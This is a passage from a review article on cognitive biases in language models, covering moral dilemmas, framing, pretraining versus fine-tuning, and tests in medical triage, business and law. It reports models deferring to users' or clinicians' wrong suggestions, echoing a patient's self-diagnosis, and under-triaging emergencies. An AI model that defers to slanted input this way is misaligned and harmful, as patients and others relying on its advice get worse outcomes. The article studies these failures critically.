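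| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12B) | 29.8% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8B) | 11.0% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9B) | 16.5% (27B) |

(B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The rate was 45.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which more often had the opposite problem, choosing to act in both versions of 22.7% of the pairs.

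These rates are probably higher than a random set of dilemmas would give. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated adherents of five moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate on these was about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their valid scenarios. More importantly, doing nothing always means answering "no" in this test, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would look severely omission-biased even if it had no preference for inaction.

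Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by asking ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families whether they approved or opposed a course of action. Huang varied which answer came first and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, with no clear sign that the model preferred to reject the proposed actions.

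GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned towards whichever answer affirmed the question, at +0.42. More reasoning cut this lean to +0.22 and also removed much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias. So the lean towards "no" is not a fixed trait of language models, and some newer ones lean towards affirming in a way that ordinary yes-or-no questions hide.

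Models do not share every human response bias. People who fill in surveys tend to agree with whatever the question says, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models and found that they instead favored "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's moral judgments. A comparison between models and people that uses only one answer format may therefore mostly measure the effect of the format. Cheung and colleagues' finding of omission bias is more secure because they varied the wording and still found the bias.

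### Lotteries: models resemble each other more than they resemble people

Among the leading models in Ge and colleagues' lottery study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most human-like choices, but they had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices. Models of the same type, reasoning or conversational, had correlations above 0.8 with each other.

When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, people moved closer to choosing by expected payoff, while the conversational models moved much further from it.

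The frame consistency score has flaws, so the finding that framing swayed people less than the conversational models is weak evidence about the size of the framing effect.

Similar parameters under one prospect-theory formula are poor evidence that people and models weigh risks by a similar process. When one version of the formula was fitted to their choices, the curvature of the value function was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the seven leading models. But when Ge and colleagues fitted a more standard version to the same human choices, the curvature for people fell to 0.04. Both versions fit the data about equally well.

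### Does language carry the bias?

One theory is that models absorb human attitudes to risk along with human language. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this on 2,550 decisions from five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Most of the decisions came from short stories about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each story offered a choice of a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option had an expected value of 0.5.

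Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest and subtracted the average score under the gain wording from the average score under the loss wording. A positive number means more risk-taking under the loss wording, as prospect theory predicts.

| Story | Difference, lowest to highest model | Models with a statistically significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 | 5 of 5 |
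| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| Naval crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 | 3 of 5 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 | 2 of 5 |
| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 | 1 of 5 (reversed) |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 | 2 of 5 (both reversed) |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 | 5 of 5 (all reversed) |

The two reasoning models, o3 and Claude with extended reasoning, were affected at least as much as the others. A single value curve like the one in prospect theory can't produce these results, since the payoffs are the same in every story. Payne concludes that the subject of the story triggers different habits of thought, which the models learned from how people write about sport, war and work.

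The largest effects may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models responded sensibly to different facts. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach would have good reason to attack when behind, and the models did so 85.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% when the game was tied. The career story has a similar flaw, except that its loss version favors the safe choice. It describes widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job, while the gain version describes growing fields. The crisis stories are closer to true rewordings, but their loss versions also warn of permanent losses that the gain versions don't mention.

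Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation instead of words, with a starting point either at or below the reference point. The models called the options equal in 396 of 400 runs when that answer was allowed. When they had to choose one, they took the certain option in every valid run, whatever the starting point. Payne takes this as proof that the bias comes from the language.

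But the notation also defined the value of a change as the change itself, and the models were asked for the option with the highest expected value. The options are equal by definition under that rule, so calling them equal shows only that the models can follow instructions. The forced choice is slightly better evidence, because a bias could have shown up in how the models broke the tie. A fairer test would keep the notation but not define how to value the outcomes.

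The French version may be the best evidence that language matters. It tells the same border story with the same numbers, but the models chose to escalate in 12 of 245 decisions in French and none of 240 in English. The difference between the gain and loss wordings was also smaller in French for all five models. This is only one story in one translation. It shows that wording affects risk-taking, but it doesn't show that the models have inherited a human bias, and no people answered Payne's questions for comparison.

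Models can also learn about framing effects from textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt gave no hint about the purpose of the question, the model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings. When the prompt named the framing effect, the model took the sure option in 99.4% of runs under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. This 62-point gap is nearly three times the one Kühberger's meta-analysis found in people.

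The gap grew to 79 points in an invented scenario unrelated to medicine, so the model was not just repeating a famous statistic. It seems to have acted out a general idea of how people behave. People show the same pattern without such a prompt, so the cause is different, at least in this model. The result comes from one model and one pair of scenarios per subject, but it suggests that experiments with recognizable textbook problems can produce the bias they are meant to detect.

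### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model at different stages of training gives more direct evidence about what causes these biases. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan describes three of them: one that was only pretrained, one that its developer fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases likely come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

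A pretrained model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so its answers may look unbiased only because they are close to random. But Centaur had plenty of practice at answering experimental questions and still lacked the biases. This suggests that the biases come from what chatbot training rewards, not from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behavior. That is plausible, since a chatbot that advises against drastic steps probably gets fewer complaints, but the study did not test which part of the training was responsible.

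Research on related biases suggests that much of the change happens early in fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases where a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user, makes a model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise give. The rate of such cases rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later stages on choices between lotteries, and they also suspect that the change comes from supervised fine-tuning.

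However, the pretrained models' internal activity already contained a faint trace of the pattern that later caused the switches, and fine-tuning made it three to five times stronger. The trace was clear only for suggested answers, and following a suggestion is different from reacting to wording that describes a gain or a loss.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which combines over 1,000 language tasks.

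The researchers scored 32 biases by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to one that has a biasing element. For anchoring, for example, the second question asks whether the model would allocate more than 74% of a budget, and then how much it would allocate. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction expected from the bias.

Three of the biases show why these two models were useful. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

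| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning, and afterwards their scores had moved in opposite directions on two of the three biases. The cause could be their different pretraining or their different fine-tuning data. To find out which, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, since chance also affects how a model turns out.

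The OLMo models' biases mostly resembled those of other OLMo models, whichever data they were fine-tuned on, and the same was true of T5. If the data determined the biases, the two models fine-tuned on Flan should have resembled each other instead. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo versions kept their negative scores and most T5 versions kept their positive ones. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets also grouped by pretraining rather than by dataset.

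Models with the same pretraining group together, but only loosely. Itzhak and colleagues measured the grouping with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, and grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028. On average, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the difference was 4%. Pretraining therefore explains more of a model's biases than the choice between these two fine-tuning datasets does, but neither comes close to determining them.

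### Why both results can be true

Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared one kind of fine-tuning with another. Suppose that fine-tuning raises omission bias from 0 to about 0.2 in one model and from 0 to about 0.5 in another with different pretraining, and that changing the fine-tuning dataset shifts either figure by only 0.05. Someone who compared the models before and after fine-tuning would attribute the bias to fine-tuning, while someone who compared only the finished models would find that they group by pretraining. Both would be right, because fine-tuning brings out the bias and pretraining determines how strongly it appears.

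Itzhak and colleagues similarly describe their results as a latent bias from pretraining that fine-tuning then brings out. Their scores fit this description well, since the biases barely showed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also reduce biases, though. Kraishan describes earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

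A bigger change in fine-tuning can probably outweigh pretraining. Flan and Tulu-2 both teach a model to follow instructions, so swapping one for the other is a fairly small change. Centaur's training differed much more from the Llama chatbot's, and the two models ended up with different biases. The reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo-3-7B also share their pretraining, but they fall on opposite sides of Ge and colleagues' divide. The cross-tuning experiment therefore doesn't show that developers can do little about these biases after pretraining.

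### What small open models can tell us about current ones

T5 dates from 2020 and OLMo-7B from 2024, and both are much smaller than the models people now consult. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept each model closer to its pretrained state and so made pretraining look more important. The Llama 2 and Mistral results reduce this concern, because their developers had fine-tuned those models in full. But the retrained models' bias scores correlated with those of the developers' versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so even the small models were not easy to reproduce.

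Size and newer training methods also change the biases themselves. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues tested, the larger model had the lower omission rate, and Huang found that newer models leaned towards affirming where older ones favored "no". Pretraining probably still gives current models some biases, because they too learn from vast amounts of human writing. No one knows how much of this effect remains after today's longer and more varied fine-tuning. The leading companies generally don't release the pretrained versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't repeat either experiment on them.

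## What has been found in medicine, business and the courts

Researchers have also tested models on tasks that resemble the work of clinics, shops and courts. Medicine has by far the most of these tests. The tests tend to add information that should hardly matter, such as a friend's opinion or a sympathetic detail about a defendant. Few reword a risk as a gain or a loss, so they are better evidence about anchoring than about framing.

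### A chatbot that judges how urgent a case is

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. A user describes symptoms, sometimes with test results, and the chatbot recommends how soon to see a clinician, a task known as triage. No one reviews the advice before the user sees it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. In each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases), they varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle such as poor insurance, and a remark passing on somebody else's opinion. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 conditions per vignette and 960 responses in total.

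The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already set the correct level for each vignette. In half of the vignettes only one level was correct, with these results:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Chatbot was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
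| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In the top row, the chatbot's errors wasted patients' time and money by sending them to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. The errors in the bottom row are far more dangerous. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), the chatbot under-triaged the patient, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses cover only two conditions. One is an asthma attack in a man who can still speak in full sentences but whose inhaler has failed to help four times. It accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it got all 128 responses right. The 52% error rate mostly reflects the asthma case, so it is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot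 misses emergencies in general.

### When a friend says it's nothing serious

The other 30 vignettes were borderline cases, in which two neighboring levels were acceptable. In these cases, the chatbot's advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when the patient passed on someone's opinion, and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when the patient did not.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a smaller ratio of about 4.5, since the odds of a shift were 32 to 208 with a remark and 8 to 232 without one. The published ratio comes from a statistical model that allows some vignettes to shift more easily than others, which usually makes an odds ratio larger. With a remark, the advice shifted in about 10 more of every 100 borderline cases than without one.

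According to the abstract, most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40, and the 40 include the eight shifts without a remark. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than false reassurance. A chatbot that followed other people's opinions in both directions could easily produce such an even split.

When someone has a swollen calf that might be a blood clot, a friend's reassuring remark could change a model's advice from "go to the emergency department" to "see a doctor within 48 hours". Physicians would often accept either answer. Of the 240 responses given after a remark, 32 shifted, and all but 2 of those stayed within the range physicians had set.

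Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a serious effect. The data are consistent with a rate of under-triage for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood tests, the chatbot under-triaged the Black patient in 4 of 8 responses and the white patient in 1 of 8. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a difference like this could easily be due to chance.

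Adding irrelevant good news had a more striking effect. In one vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal blood test results, which don't make such a patient any safer. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

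### OpenAI's reply and a retest on other models

OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was misleading about how ChatGPT performs in real conversations. The company told Medical Economics that it had built the chatbot to talk with patients who answer follow-up questions, not to give a single recommendation based on one message.

The journal's reviewers had made similar points before publication. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer questioned whether the vignettes resembled what real patients write. Another objected to the forced choice of a level and to the small number of emergencies, and later remarked that the chatbot looked better when the textbook emergencies were also counted. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete vignettes probably make the task easier, so errors with real patients would be at least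 as common. That reasonably answers the concern about messy messages, but not the one about follow-up questions, which the prompt had forbidden.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. They also varied whether the model had to answer with a letter or could write freely. Two language models sorted the free answers into the four levels.

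| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The last column covers the four vignettes behind the 52%. The same models miss a sixth of these emergencies or half of them, depending on how they have to answer. But the free-text answers scored as misses were mostly sensible advice. For the ketoacidosis symptoms, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The sorting models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they often put such answers in the 24–48 hour category. A patient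 who acts on the whole answer is much safer than that score implies, although a frightened patient may not read to the end.

The answer format does not always shift answers in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

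Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate is due to how it was measured. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out a real problem with ChatGPT Health, which they couldn't test because it was unavailable in their region. They also retested only the plain condition of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no obstacle to care and no remark from a friend. ChatGPT Health had triaged three of the four emergencies correctly in that condition. One of the three was the symptoms-only asthma attack, which it got wrong in all 15 other conditions, so the plain condition makes its triage look more accurate than it was overall.

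The anchoring result has had much less scrutiny. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 conditions of each symptoms-only emergency, asthma and ketoacidosis. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 conditions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the patient relayed an opinion. Anchoring may affect clear emergencies as well as borderline cases, at least in that model.

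ChatGPT Health has also changed since January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other physicians. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that OpenAI has since opened the feature to US adults, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers. The newer models are probably better at triage, but OpenAI's evaluation did not repeat the 60 vignettes, so it can't show whether a friend's remark still changes the advice.

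### Biases in treatment advice, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases in medical advice, using two versions of a short case for each bias. They asked the models to answer as 500 different clinicians with varying specialties and years of experience.

One case was a framing test, much like the lung cancer question that McNeil and colleagues put to patients and physicians in 1982. Petrova (2025) found in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of responses when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. The gap of 63 percentage points compares with 34 in earlier research on physicians. A patient whose doctor entered the mortality figures would probably have received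 advice against an operation that the model usually recommended when given survival figures.

The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's diagnoses. It listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis in every response when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but in only 26% when it opened with a history of chronic lung disease. GPT-4 was much less prone than people usually are to base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. It calculated the probability of disease correctly in over 90% of responses, whether the disease was common or rare.

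Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its other biases were in the opposite direction to those of humans. The characteristics of the 500 simulated clinicians made no significant difference, so they were in effect 500 runs of one model and provide less evidence than 500 different clinicians would.

Both models are now far out of date. Newer work has looked mainly at anchoring, and reasoning has not reliably removed it. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* found anchoring rates from 6.9% for DeepSeek R1 to 26.4% for GPT-5.1, with Grok 4 second highest at 23.6%. All three are reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 had both been among the steady models in Ge and colleagues' lotteries, so steadiness there did not predict anchoring on a diagnosis. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to correct its first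 idea, but also more room to justify it. In one case, Grok 4 fixed on the patient's neurological symptoms and then invented an explanation for a finding that didn't fit.

DeepSeek R1 had a much lower rate than DeepSeek V3.1 (22.2%), which shares its base model but had different later training. This agrees with the evidence that fine-tuning can change a bias considerably. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning versions of the same models, and found that reasoning did not protect against these biases.

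The supposed source of a suggestion also affects a model's answer. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the evidence in a case and then suggested a wrong diagnosis, attributed either to a clinician or to a lay person. On one set of skin cases, final accuracy averaged 61.0% after the lay person's suggestion and 34.1% after the clinician's. For Med42-70B, a model specialized in medicine, the figures were 71.7% and 14.1%. On another set, drawn from medical exam questions, the difference was 20 to 38 points for the four medical models and 5 to 15 points for the three general ones.

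In every model, when a correct answer changed after a clinician's suggestion, it became a wrong diagnosis more often than a refusal to choose. Clinicians are right more often than lay people, so giving their suggestions more weight is reasonable in itself, but the models already had the complete evidence and could have declined to answer. A doctor who enters a mistaken first guess and asks for a second opinion may therefore just get the same guess back.

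### Ordering stock

In the newsvendor problem, a well-studied business task, a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. The seller bases the decision on the purchase cost, the selling price and the likely demand.

Suppose a shop buys a magazine for $9 and sells it for $12. Unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. One more copy earns $3 if it sells and loses $9 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering only if its chance of selling is at least 9 / (3 + 9), or 75%. The chance of selling the 75th copy is 1 − 75/300, or 75%, so the best order is 75. If the magazine cost $3, the required chance would fall to 25% and the best order would rise to 225.

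People tend to order stock too close to average demand, so they buy too much of a low-margin product and too little of a high-margin one. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found the same tendency in all three models tested. The errors persisted even when the models had the formula for the best order. In one low-margin condition, with average demand of 150 units, people ordered about 59 units too many and GPT-4 about 100 too many.

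Errors of that size would be expensive for the shop with the $9 magazine:

| Order | Average profit |
| --- | --- |
| 75 (the best order) | $112.50 |
| 134 (59 too many, the human error) | $42.88 |
| 150 (average demand) | $0 |
| 175 (100 too many, GPT-4's error) | −$87.50 |

The owner would make some money by copying the typical person and lose money by copying GPT-4. If the best order in that condition was also 75, GPT-4's order went past the average, so a pull towards the average can't fully explain it.

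GPT-4 is an old model. Current reasoning models would probably do much better because the question contains every number they need. Real orders are harder because a shop owner rarely knows the distribution of demand, and a model that has to guess it may well start from last month's average.

### Advice on investments

An investment adviser built on a language model reads company reports, prices and news, and returns a forecast or a recommendation to buy or sell. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) evaluates how models make financial decisions under human bias, which an adviser faces when its inputs include other people's slanted opinions.

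Other research has found biases that occur without such an opinion. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) reviews studies in which models favored particular sectors or company sizes, and others in which a model's choice between two investments depended on the order in which they were listed. A saver who asks which of two funds to buy could get a different answer by reversing the order.

Asking several models may not help much, because a saver who consults five chatbots about a stock may get fewer than five independent opinions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes correlated bias among independent trading signals from language models. In Ge and colleagues' lotteries, models of the same type also made very similar choices.

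### A model as an appeal judge

A model that helps a judge would read the facts, the lower court's decision and the relevant precedent, and recommend upholding or overturning the decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

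Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The professional judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried without success to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, and they describe it as a formalist judge.

Like GPT-4o, students in the same experiment followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so the model differed from experienced judges but not from people in general. Whether the difference is an improvement depends on the case. GPT-4o would give a fairer hearing to a defendant who makes a bad impression, but it might show no mercy to one with an unusual claim to it.

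A model that resists sympathy can still be strongly affected by wording, as the same GPT-4o was in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios. Those scenarios had no correct answer, whereas Posner and Saran's appeal had a precedent to follow. A model may therefore be steadier on whether a ruling follows precedent than on whether a client should accept a settlement or risk a trial. But Posner and Saran used only one case, and even in Payne's military scenarios the size of the framing effect varied from story to story.

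*FramingQA* (2026) extends framing tests to law, along with medicine, finance and robotics. Each question includes either the correct answer or a wrong one. For example, a client asks "Is my contract void because of fraud?" when the contract is void for another reason. This is closer to anchoring than to the disease problem. Many people would ask a chatbot legal questions this way, since they usually already have a theory.

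### What vignettes cannot show about harm in use

A vignette gives the model a fixed set of facts, but in real use the facts it gets depend on the person asking. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but much less accurate advice when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details or misunderstood the model's first answer. The model also responded differently to similar symptoms, and a test with complete vignettes misses all of these errors.

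The mix of cases affects the score as well. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time on 50 vignettes, half of which were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% there, but only 13% on the 30 clear-cut vignettes in the ChatGPT Health study. Neither mix matches what users ask, so the scores don't predict how many users will get bad advice.

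Real records often don't contain a correct answer. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested Jev and 15 similar models. The best were right in 72.1% of synthetic cases. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%. That algorithm makes its own mistakes, so the lower figure doesn't show that the models do worse on real patients.

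One way around this is to use what happened to the patient later. Researchers at UT Southwestern used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one in each pair later got worse. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that adding a single stigmatizing detail made models move some of the patients who were about to get worse down the queue. This test comes closer to showing harm than any vignette study, although no hospital treated patients in the order the models chose.

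Patients also don't always follow the advice they are given. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of AI triage tools in general, not just language models. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Ignoring the advice can protect a patient from a bad recommendation or deprive them of the benefit of a good one. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% across the studies, and none reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. That is mildly reassuring, but a patient who stays at home after bad advice and gets worse may never appear in the records of the service that gave it.

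eWeek reports a lawsuit in Florida alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. Linking such a case to a framing effect would require the patient's exact words, the model version that answered, and repeated runs of that version with the same facts worded differently.

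## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

The usual safeguard against bad advice from a model is to have a person check the advice. But the way the patient described the problem, or any rewording by the model, can slant the recommendation before the reviewer reads it.

### When the patient has already decided

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when patients bring one to a chatbot. They took 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o-mini play both an ordinary patient, who described the case fully, and a biased one, who believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest without leaving it out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of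 four answers.

| Model | Correct with an ordinary patient | Correct with a biased patient | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

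Between 46.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 81.0% (ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo) of a model's errors repeated the patient's own diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with one third, the share expected by chance when each case has three wrong answers. That benchmark is too low because they had the patient suggest the most plausible wrong answer, which would probably account for more than a third of a model's errors even without the suggestion. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because it is measured on the same model and the same cases.

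Added instructions helped only a little. Telling the six conversational models to consider all relevant medical aspects improved their scores by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about bias in the patient's account raised ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 7.8 points but lowered the scores of two other models. Asking them to separate objective facts from opinions before deciding lowered the scores of four of the six.

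Zuo and colleagues also gave the conversations to o1-mini for the final diagnosis. Accuracy with biased patients rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Much of this gain comes from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower on transcripts with biased patients than on those with unbiased patients, compared with a drop of 2.1 points when it interviewed the patients itself. A second reader who has only the transcript seems to take on some of the bias, and a doctor reviewing a chat log is in much the same position.

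These drops are probably larger than those in ordinary consultations, because the simulated patient never wavered and the models are old. A fixed self-diagnosis is closer to anchoring than to a framing effect. Biased input also affects models outside medicine, and it can come from clinicians as well as patients. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) found that biased statements at the end of a prompt lowered accuracy on general and financial questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 cases, with either expert or deliberately misleading context from a clinician. A doctor's input can therefore slant the advice that the same doctor later reviews.

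### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also add a slant that was not in its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on reviews.

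Most of the changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries turned a neutral source negative, and 9% to 13% turned a negative one neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. No model turned more than 2.2% of either set from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative.

The 21.86% figure probably overstates the distortion, because any labeling mistake by GPT-4o-mini can count as a change and some changes are fair. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and ends by returning it. The summary is mostly about the faults, which moves the label from neutral to negative. That change is fair because the customer returned the tablet. Alessa and colleagues also did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision, and their models are small or old by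 current standards.

The finding still matters for review, because summaries of research and standards of care are among the main uses of AI that physicians reported to the American Medical Association. A doctor who reads that "a substantial minority of patients did not benefit" can't tell that the original paper reported a 60% success rate in a neutral tone. Comparing the summary with the source would reveal the change, but the summary is meant to save the doctor from reading the source. Instructing Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment barely changed its rate, which went from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews.

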